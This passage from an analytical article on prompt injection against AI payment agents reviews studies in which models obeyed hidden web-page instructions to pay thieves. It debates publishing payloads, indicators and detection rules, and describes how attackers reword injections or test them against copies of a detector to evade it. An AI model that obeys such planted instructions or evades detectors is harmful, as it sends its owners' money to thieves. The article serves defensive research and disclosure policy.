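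In a second test, Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked the same 26 models which websites they could trust for DeBank. No model accepted the fake site when Zscaler supplied the real one for comparison. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it appeared among other web pages without the real address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only site shown. Zscaler reports two failures out of 26, although the two models failed under different conditions. A list of approved payees could help a payment agent in a similar way, by giving it something reliable to compare a new payee with.

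### Who benefits when a report names the models

Someone who knows the names of the four models can avoid them when choosing a model for a payment agent, and an owner who already uses one can switch or require approval for payments. The names matter most for the two Llama models. Meta lets anyone download them, so it cannot repair the copies that people already run, whereas Google can change the Gemini models on its own servers.

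A private report would also have helped Google and Meta, but Zscaler's post does not mention one. If Zscaler did not notify the two companies, they found out at the same time as thieves which of their models had paid.

Naming a vulnerable model helps thieves less than naming a vulnerable version of ordinary software. Thieves can often scan the internet for machines that run the vulnerable version, but someone who plants text on a web page usually cannot tell which model is reading it. They also do not need to know, since the same page reaches every agent that visits. The name is more useful against a particular product whose maker advertises which model it uses, but a thief could also test that model to find out whether it is vulnerable, as Zscaler did.

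Publishing the model names together with the payload is more dangerous, because a thief then learns which text works on which models. Zscaler's screenshots show parts of the text, and readers could use its list of sites to find the rest while the pages were online. Zscaler could have named the models and left out the screenshots, and the warning would have been just as useful to buyers.

### Attempts and losses

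None of the four publications documents a victim. The scam advertisement was meant to get past an AI system that reviews adverts, but Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a system in actual use. Sewani's conclusion describes every case as ending in a real-world action, although the evidence consists of web pages and does not show what any agent did after reading them.

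Zscaler found that the wallet meant to receive the 0.0012 ETH had received larger payments, and thinks the operator may have used it in earlier attacks. SC Media confirms that none of the payments matched the amount on the page. Some might have come from the operator's other sites, since the running-shoe page also took cryptocurrency and asked for more money, but neither Zscaler nor SC Media makes that connection.

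The wallet's transaction history doesn't prove that nobody paid for the fake licence, because card payments went through Stripe and left no trace on the blockchain. Stripe could check how many people bought it, but might be unable to tell whether a deceived agent or a deceived developer made each purchase.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an incident entry written by an AI system, reports without sufficient evidence that the two campaigns caused financial losses, and it classifies the harm as having happened. This may be based on the payments in Zscaler's sandbox, which were not real. A count of incidents in the OECD's collection would give this one the same weight as the theft from Grok's wallet, in which the thief did take the tokens.

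### What happens to a list of malicious sites

Indicators help most when they reach someone who can block the payments. Unit 42 listed two Stripe links and a PayPal link. Stripe and PayPal could close the accounts behind those links, which would protect every agent, including those whose owners never read the report. Unit 42 shared its findings with the other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, but does not mention contacting Stripe or PayPal.

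The list of sites had less effect. Sewani described the page with the $5,000 request as active about seven weeks after Unit 42 published its address. Unless Sewani's observation was old, publication had not led anyone to take the page down. The running-shoe site reappeared in Zscaler's list four months after Unit 42's report. Zscaler linked it to nine other sites through the operator's GitHub account, so a defender who had blocked only the address published in March would still have been exposed to those nine.

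Lists are also copied without their explanations. According to OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a feed from the security firm AlienVault contained five of Sewani's ten domains by 23 April, with no description beside any of them. The five included the site with the $5,000 request and the site whose owner wanted credit in AI summaries. A company that blocks everything in the feed would block both, although blocking the second gives no protection from theft.

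Unit 42 rated each of its cases by severity, which helps readers distinguish pranks (rated low) from attempts to obtain money (rated high). But its list of addresses omits the ratings and includes a low-rated joke alongside the payment pages, so software that copies only the list loses the distinction.

### When an agent reads the write-up

A payload in a report on prompt injection can attack an AI agent that reads the report. Reports on software flaws don't normally pose this risk to the people or programs that read them. The risk is greatest for agents that collect threat news for security teams, because they are likely to read such reports and may have access to a company's defences.

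Unit 42's report opens with two warnings. The first advises people not to give the page to an AI agent. The second tells any agent reading the page to treat it as educational, ignore the commands in it, and not read the text in the images or follow the links in the list of addresses.

This warning is itself an instruction on a web page, so it works only if the agent obeys such instructions, which is also what makes an injection work. An agent that ignores them all is safe without the warning. The warning can help an agent that is unsure how to treat the page, but it cannot guarantee safety. In 5,200 tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models recognised an injection and followed it anyway six times.

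Unit 42 also showed most payloads as screenshots, so an agent that reads only text would miss them. But the images have alt text, the written descriptions that software reads aloud to blind people. One description repeats a harmless injection word for word, and an agent would read it. Removing the descriptions would be unfair to blind readers, but each one could describe the attack pattern without quoting the injection.

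All three security companies put brackets around the dots in web addresses, a common practice that keeps people from opening a malicious site by clicking accidentally. It does little to stop a language model, which can easily reconstruct the real address. Neither Forcepoint nor Zscaler added a warning for AI agents. Sewani's post also quotes fragments of several payloads in its text.

The danger each time an agent reads a published injection is probably small. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing real injections. Small models followed the injection in 4.2% of trials, and models with private weights in 0.6%. Models complied in 3.9% of trials when given only the page's plain text, and in 1.1% when given its full code. An agent that reduces a write-up to plain text may similarly lose the layout that marks a payload as an example. None of these models had tools,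 so the figures don't show how often an agent would act on what it read.

#### Warnings that look like attacks

Security software can make the opposite mistake and treat a write-up as an attack. Google found that most of the injections in its first search were educational material. Khodayari and colleagues found that 57% of the 27,860 matches in the archive they searched were not injections. Sewani describes the same problem at Forcepoint, where phrases that identify attacks also appear in articles that explain them.

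A company that blocks every page containing such a phrase would keep its agents from reading advisories. People who rely on those agents for news could then miss warnings written for them as operators. Sewani suggests checking whether the author hid the text and whether it gives the AI an order or quotes one as an example. These checks take more work than matching phrases, and the company would also have to decide how much to reveal about them.

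### Whether criminals copy published attacks

Injections on websites are highly repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the ones they found into 363 templates, allowing for small variations in wording, and 54 of those templates accounted for 95% of the injections. People evidently copy these texts or get them from a common source. One template appeared on 1,018 hosts, almost always once on each, which probably reflects a shared server setting rather than separate decisions by each site's owner. The researchers did not trace any template to its origin. Most of the common templates are pranks or attempts to keep AI systems away.

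Sewani inferred from similar wording on several sites that attackers were using organised tools. Ten sites are weak evidence for this, especially since some of the injections seem to have been jokes. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the reports by Forcepoint and Google and concluded that neither had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

The operator that Zscaler investigated reused one method on ten sites with different cover stories, but that doesn't show where the idea came from. SC Media noticed that the code on the fake documentation page had an explanatory comment at every step, which is typical of code written by AI. The operator may therefore have asked a model for the page instead of adapting a researcher's example.

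The best evidence of a criminal market comes from *Notes from Underground*, by the security company Proofpoint. Proofpoint found people on closed criminal forums advertising software that puts injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, dates the research to July 2026 and adds that Proofpoint had not established that criminals were using the techniques widely.

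Proofpoint's examples were designed to steal files and passwords, not to make payments. Some may not have worked. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would read the instructions in one PDF as the seller intended. A thief who used such a tool to collect $3 payments would need 50 a month just to cover the subscription. Proofpoint suspects that most criminals have had little reason to change methods because deceiving people still works well.

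Researchers had predicted that criminals would adopt a way of hiding text in messages, and Proofpoint confirmed in its article that criminals were testing it. The criminals might have learned the method from the researchers, but spammers and job applicants could have thought of it too. Proofpoint also mentions the scam advertisement from Unit 42's report, but doesn't suggest that any seller had copied it.

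Google looked for copying more directly and found no significant number of web pages using the data-stealing prompts that researchers had published in 2025. It concluded that attackers had not yet used that research on a large scale. This is the closest thing to a test of whether published payloads spread, and the result is reassuring but limited. Google searched only the public web up to February 2026, excluding most social media, and attackers could have used the same prompts in email. Some published attacks were also no longer worth copying, such as EchoLeak, which Microsoft had fixed before its finders described it.

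None of this evidence traces a criminal's injection to a defensive publication. Researchers could make such tracing easier by including distinctive but unnecessary wording in any payload they publish and searching later editions of Common Crawl for it. The search would miss thieves who reword the payload before using it, for example by asking an AI system to do so.

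## Whether to publish detection rules

In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (April 2025), the security researcher Michael Bargury argued that people who find a successful prompt injection should share it openly instead of reporting it privately to the vendor. His premise is that nobody can fix prompt injection. A vendor can block one prompt, but researchers will find another, often on the same day. If the vendor announces a fix, customers relax even though their agents are as easy to deceive as before.

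Bargury compares injections to malware. Security companies share each new virus as soon as possible rather than reporting it to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows, and nobody claims that blocking one virus has fixed malware. Bargury would reserve private disclosure for flaws in an agent's architecture, since vendors can make risky design choices without realising it. He also thinks customers need vivid public examples to judge how much risk a vendor has accepted on their behalf.

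### How far the malware comparison goes

As Bargury notes, defenders usually share the malware's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. Defenders can therefore publish a virus's hash to help others block it without giving them a copy.

A hash is almost useless against prompt injection, because a thief can change the hash by changing one word of the injection. Malware authors also alter their files to get new hashes, but they have to keep the program working, whereas an AI system can reword an injection hundreds of times in minutes. To help others recognise reworded versions, a defender has to publish either the payload or a detection rule. The malware comparison therefore supports publishing rules more than it supports publishing payloads.

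Defenders already have tools for writing such rules. YARA is a widely used language for describing features that many versions of a malicious file share, and NOVA, an open-source tool, does something similar for prompts. According to dogesec, which works on threat intelligence software, matching the exact text of a prompt is brittle, while a NOVA rule can also capture how the prompt behaves. NOVA's developer, Thomas Roccia, also created PromptIntel, a platform for sharing hostile prompts. Filigran offers software that copies each prompt's full text, and its NOVA rule if it has one, from PromptIntel into a company's threat database. This is close to what Bargury proposed, but it spreads payloads along with the rules.

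Defenders can sometimes write detection rules without the original payload. After Anthropic reported a misuse of its models without publishing the exact prompts, the article on NOVA presented rules based on what those prompts might have looked like. Without the real prompts, outsiders can't check whether the rules would have caught them.

Bargury's division between injections and architecture is also hard to apply, because one report often concerns both. x402warden demonstrated the AgentKit flaw with a plain request for payment, which worked because the toolkit had no approval step. Publishing that request immediately would have revealed the flaw, even if the finder had reported the missing step privately. If the vendor can add a limit that stops the theft, the finder has a good reason to wait for it before publishing the injection.

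Such limits prevent many thefts. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argues that developers should fix the application's architecture where they can, instead of adding rules they hope the model will follow. Thacker's exception is an AI system that reviews security logs. An attacker who writes text into the logs could make the system ignore a real attack, and limiting its actions would not help, because the harm comes from its failure to act. Dishonest product recommendations, as in the AP2 tests, are a similar problem, so a shopping agent depends more on recognising malicious text to avoid making them.

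### Three kinds of defensive knowledge

Defenders can publish indicators, rules for recognising malicious text, or limits on what an agent may do. Thieves can read all three, which reduces the usefulness of some much more than others.

| Defensive knowledge | What a thief can do after reading it | Value that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators, such as domains and wallet addresses | Switch to a new domain or address | Little for blocking that thief, but defenders can still search for past payments |
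| Rules for recognising malicious text | Reword the text until the rule misses it | Some, mainly against careless thieves and copied attacks |
| Limits, such as spending caps, approved recipients and confirmation by the user | Ask for less, or deceive the person who confirms | Most of it |

A thief can create a new wallet address in seconds, but opening a new bank account under a false name takes more work, so publishing a bank account number hinders the thief for longer. Publishing either one also lets owners check whether their agents have already paid the thief, who can't erase the records of those payments by switching to a new address or account.

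A detection rule loses its value less visibly than a blocked domain does. Defenders may notice that attempts from a blocked domain have stopped after a thief abandons it. But if a thief rewords an injection to get past a rule, the alarms stop too, and the agent's owner may think the attacks have ended.

Limits on what an agent can pay lose the least effectiveness when published. Suppose Billwren, the imaginary agent that pays invoices, can pay only 40 approved suppliers. A thief who learns about this limit still can't receive a payment without getting onto the list or taking over a supplier's account. The owner should still keep the suppliers' names and the exact amount of any spending cap private. A thief could use the names to choose whom to impersonate. A thief who knows that Billwren can spend $100 may ask for $99, while one who doesn't may ask for $500, get nothing and alert the owner.

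User confirmation also works when everyone knows about it. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the agent in the Atlas browser is designed to ask the user before completing a purchase. A thief who knows this still has to make the purchase look acceptable to a person as well as to the model.

Many published defences have failed against attackers who adapted to them. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself failed this way, while a fixed check outside the model let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The check blocked much the same text that the researchers counted as a leak, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The attacks also targeted secrets rather than payments, and the study recommends testing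 tools from Swept AI, where some of the researchers work. But the result agrees with the simpler case of a list of payees, where an account number is either on the list or not.

### The case for openness

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy, so that an army could lose it to the enemy without harm. Only the key has to stay secret, and the army can easily change the key. Designers of modern encryption follow this principle when they publish their methods for anyone to test.

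Limits on a payment agent fit Kerckhoffs's principle well. Everyone can know that the owner must approve new payees, as long as thieves can't give that approval. The principle is harder to apply to a text detector, which has no key to change. If a thief gets a copy, the company may have to train a new detector. The principle implies that a wallet's safety should not depend on thieves never seeing the detector, but it doesn't oblige the company to publish it.

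The best practical argument for openness is that outsiders can find faults. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen released detectors, setting each to flag 1% of harmless texts. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which simulates the records that an agent's tools return. PIGuard's developers had released its training data, so Liu could look for the reason, and found that the data included 1,116 full examples from BIPIA. The best detector on AgentDojo, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the injections there. Liu found no overlap between that detector's training data and the tests, but its developers had trained it on text in the form that agents read.

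Liu also found that PIGuard's false alarms could stop legitimate payments. In one task, the user asked an agent to change a password and pay a bill. PIGuard treated the harmless message confirming the new password as an injection, so a system that stopped at every alarm would have left the bill unpaid. At its default setting, PIGuard would have interrupted 59.8% of the AgentDojo tasks, which a company that chose it for its BIPIA score would not have expected. However, only two of the fifteen detectors came with enough information about their training for Liu to audit them, so a detector that anyone can download may still not be fully open to inspection.

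Small operators can run an open detector on their own computers without sending their invoices to another company. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 61% and 69% of the injections in Liu's main AgentDojo test. At their default settings they flagged at most 0.6% of harmless tool outputs. A small firm would benefit from either, but would still need limits on payments because each missed roughly a third of the injections.

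Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, also favours sharing attack techniques, arguing that capable attackers can already automate the search for new injections and that defenders need to know how attacks work. Miessler considers a defence worth having even if it stops only 50% to 90% of attacks. The evidence Miessler cites is weak because it came from Miessler's own AI research system and the results were mixed. Miessler adds that careful testers publish techniques but withhold the exact prompts that worked against their clients.

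### The case for secrecy

As with the detector for Grover's fake news, thieves can use a published injection detector to filter their own attacks. Suppose it catches 90% of the versions a thief writes. Without a copy, the thief has to try them on a real agent, and on average the detector will catch nine before one gets past. With a copy, the thief can test them privately and send only the one that gets past, so the agent's owner gets no warning. David C recommends that operators record failed actions because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, and the failures can reveal the attackers early. Publishing the detector lets attackers do some of that refining where operators can't record it.

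Keeping a detector secret helps only if the company that runs it also restricts testing. A thief can subscribe to a closed detector, or open an account with an agent that uses it, and see which messages it blocks. The company can limit the number of tests, check customers' identities and investigate anyone who submits many similar messages. It can't do any of this once people have downloaded the detector.

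OpenAI uses private information to look for attacks before thieves find them. It trained an AI attacker to search for injections that work on the Atlas agent, and let the attacker see the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in external reports. OpenAI used such attacks to train a new version of the agent and published one example after releasing the update. The ElizaOS experiment also showed that developers can train a model on attacks without publishing them. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI gained from keeping the agent's reasoning secret.

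In *NIST Published The Mathematical Proof Of My AI Security Work*, Cox (2026) objects to public collections of prompts because attackers can take one that someone has already tested and vary it slightly. Cox cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that for any guardrail, some prompt can get past it. The proof supports less than Cox claims, because it doesn't show how long a thief would need to find such a prompt or how much time a published example would save. It also applies to guardrails that a company keeps secret.

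An experiment in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to Cox's point. Injections collected from live websites succeeded on at most 4% of tasks when the researchers replayed them unchanged, but far more often once adapted. A published payload that rarely works as written can therefore become dangerous after someone modifies it. However, the researchers always started from an existing injection, so the experiment doesn't show how much harder it would have been to start without one.

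A precise detection rule can give a thief a similar starting point, because it describes the text it is meant to catch. Zscaler withheld its detection rule but published screenshots of the payloads, which probably helped thieves more than the rule would have.

### What happened with malware, intrusion and spam rules

Defenders have shared detection rules for ordinary attacks for more than twenty years. They use YARA to detect malware, the open-source program Snort to check network traffic, and SpamAssassin to filter email. Attackers can read the public rules for all three, but defenders still find the rules useful, partly because many attackers reuse old tools without checking whether a rule already covers them.

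Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much access to a filter helps a spammer. Without feedback from the filter, a spammer could get half of the blocked messages through by adding 150 words or fewer to each. A spammer who could test messages against the filter needed only 30. Withholding access therefore made the attack harder but did not prevent it. The advantage came from testing messages rather than reading the filter's rules, so a spammer could gain much of it from a filter that keeps its rules secret but allows unlimited tests.

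Public rules can also help attackers cause false alarms. *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS* (Patton, Yurcik and Doss, 2001) showed that someone who knows Snort's rules can send traffic that triggers them without carrying out a real attack. A flood of false alarms may hide the real one or lead the owner to switch the detector off. Payment agents, whose owners already have reason to switch off a detector that interrupts more than half of their tasks, would be vulnerable to the same trick.

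The evidence on indicators supports sharing them more widely. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the lists of indicators sold by two leading threat intelligence companies and found almost no overlap. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both companies tracked, the average overlap was 2.5% to 4.0%. A defender who buys one list therefore misses most of the indicators on the other.

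Attackers have made much more direct use of published attack tools. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* gives the example of Mimikatz, a password-extracting program that state-sponsored attackers began using routinely almost immediately after its release. Evidence about detection rules is thinner. The studies of Snort and spam filters show what attackers can do with knowledge of a defence, but neither compares victims' losses before and after a rule's publication.

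### Open and closed detectors

Tests from 2025 and 2026 don't show that either open or closed detectors are generally better. *PromptArmor* (2025) found that a closed general-purpose model made far fewer errors than an open classifier. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared an open detector with Lakera Guard, a closed commercial product. Chen and colleagues compared closed general-purpose models with BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector they trained from an open model.

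| Material tested | Detector | Injections missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | Open DeBERTa classifier | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| Agent tasks | GPT-4.1 (closed) | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Two public collections of prompts | PIGuard (open) | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| Two public collections of prompts | Lakera Guard (closed) | 4.4% | 14.4% |
| Web pages in HTML | BrowseSafe-Guard (trained from an open model) | 2.1% | 1.4% |
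| Web pages in HTML | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 3.5% | 14.3% |

At the rates Waibl and colleagues measured, Lakera Guard would flag 144 of 1,000 honest invoices, and PIGuard would flag three. But invoices may not resemble the prompts in their test collections. In Liu's AgentDojo test, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless texts at its default setting, about 100 times the rate Waibl and colleagues found. Waibl and colleagues ran the injection test only once and did not test agents.

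Lakera advertises a false alarm rate of 0.1% to 0.2%. *Gate AI* (2026), which presents a competing product, points out that this figure comes from Lakera's internal benchmark. Waibl and colleagues don't sell detectors, so the 14.4% rate they measured is better evidence of how the product performs on unfamiliar text. They could do this without seeing inside the product, though they could not audit its training data as Liu did for PIGuard.

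General-purpose models did worse in the same study, catching at most 69.2% of injections. But the researchers had asked them to look for harmful requests, and an injection may ask for something that looks harmless. In *WebAgentGuard* (2026), GPT-4.1 was the best of the closed models, while one open model with seven billion parameters caught only 3.4% of the attacks. The open model's size may explain that gap more than its openness does.

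BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage too, because Chen and colleagues trained and tested it on different parts of the same collection. Liu's results suggest it could be less accurate on other material. A detector's training and the question it is asked seem to matter more than whether its maker has released it.

A detector can be useful even if it runs on the same model as the agent. Chen and colleagues tested fifteen models both as agents and as detectors. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack in a separate test. Checking the page first could therefore have stopped many of these failures, but it would also have caused false alarms.

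All the detection results in the table come from fixed sets of attacks, so they don't measure what a thief gains from having a copy of the detector. To measure that, researchers could give one group of testers a copy and another group only a limited number of attempts, then compare how soon each succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which people developed new attacks against AI systems. CAISI, a US government centre, ran it with the security company Gray Swan and others. Researchers could make this comparison in a similar contest, which would also let outsiders test a detector without its maker publishing it.

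### Sharing within a trusted group

Defenders can also share a rule with each other without publishing it. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. RED information is only for the individuals who receive it. Recipients may share AMBER information with people who need it in their own organisation and its clients, while AMBER+STRICT limits this to the organisation. GREEN information may circulate in the wider security community but not in public, and CLEAR information has no restrictions. The labels depend on trust because they don't technically prevent anyone from copying the information.

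The maker of Billwren could label parts of one report differently. It could send the payload to a few engineers at the model maker as RED, and a detection rule to banks and security companies as AMBER. The thief's account number and the advice to require owner approval for every new payee could be CLEAR, because owners need both and the advice is still useful when thieves know it.

FS-ISAC, a non-profit organisation, lets financial firms share information about attacks. The Security Alliance, which wrote the safe harbour agreement for white hats, runs a similar centre for the cryptocurrency sector called SEAL-ISAC. These groups are well suited to sharing information about attacks on payment agents because their members can block accounts and transfers. If one bank recognises a thief's account and reports it to the group, others can stop payments to it before their own customers lose money.

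Some services restrict access by price instead. 0DIN, Mozilla's threat feed for AI systems, sells detection rules and reports on attacks against models. Customers get summary data and downloadable tests for free but have to pay for the full prompts and automated access. A fee keeps out casual readers, but a thief who expects to steal more than the subscription costs can pay it. A trusted group therefore also needs to check who its members are.

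A large group can't expect to keep a rule secret forever, because each member adds to the risk of a leak. Members may also put the rule into products that thieves can buy and test. Restricted sharing mainly gives defenders a head start. For example, Cisco, which maintains Snort, gives new rules to paying subscribers 30 days before other registered users. A similar delay could work for rules about injections, but most wallet addresses would be useless for blocking by the time they were released, because thieves can replace them much sooner.

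Small firms that run their own payment agents are the main group left out, because they usually don't qualify for FS-ISAC. They benefit indirectly when a bank blocks a thief's account, but not if the thief uses a bank or wallet provider outside FS-ISAC. Independent researchers may also lack access, so they can't check whether a restricted rule works or blocks honest payments.

An open-source project such as ElizaOS could not add a restricted detection rule to its software without publishing the rule. Its developers could instead let agent owners send text to a hosted detector that keeps the rule private. The owners would then have to trust the host with their invoices and messages, and decide whether their agents should keep making payments when the detector is unavailable.
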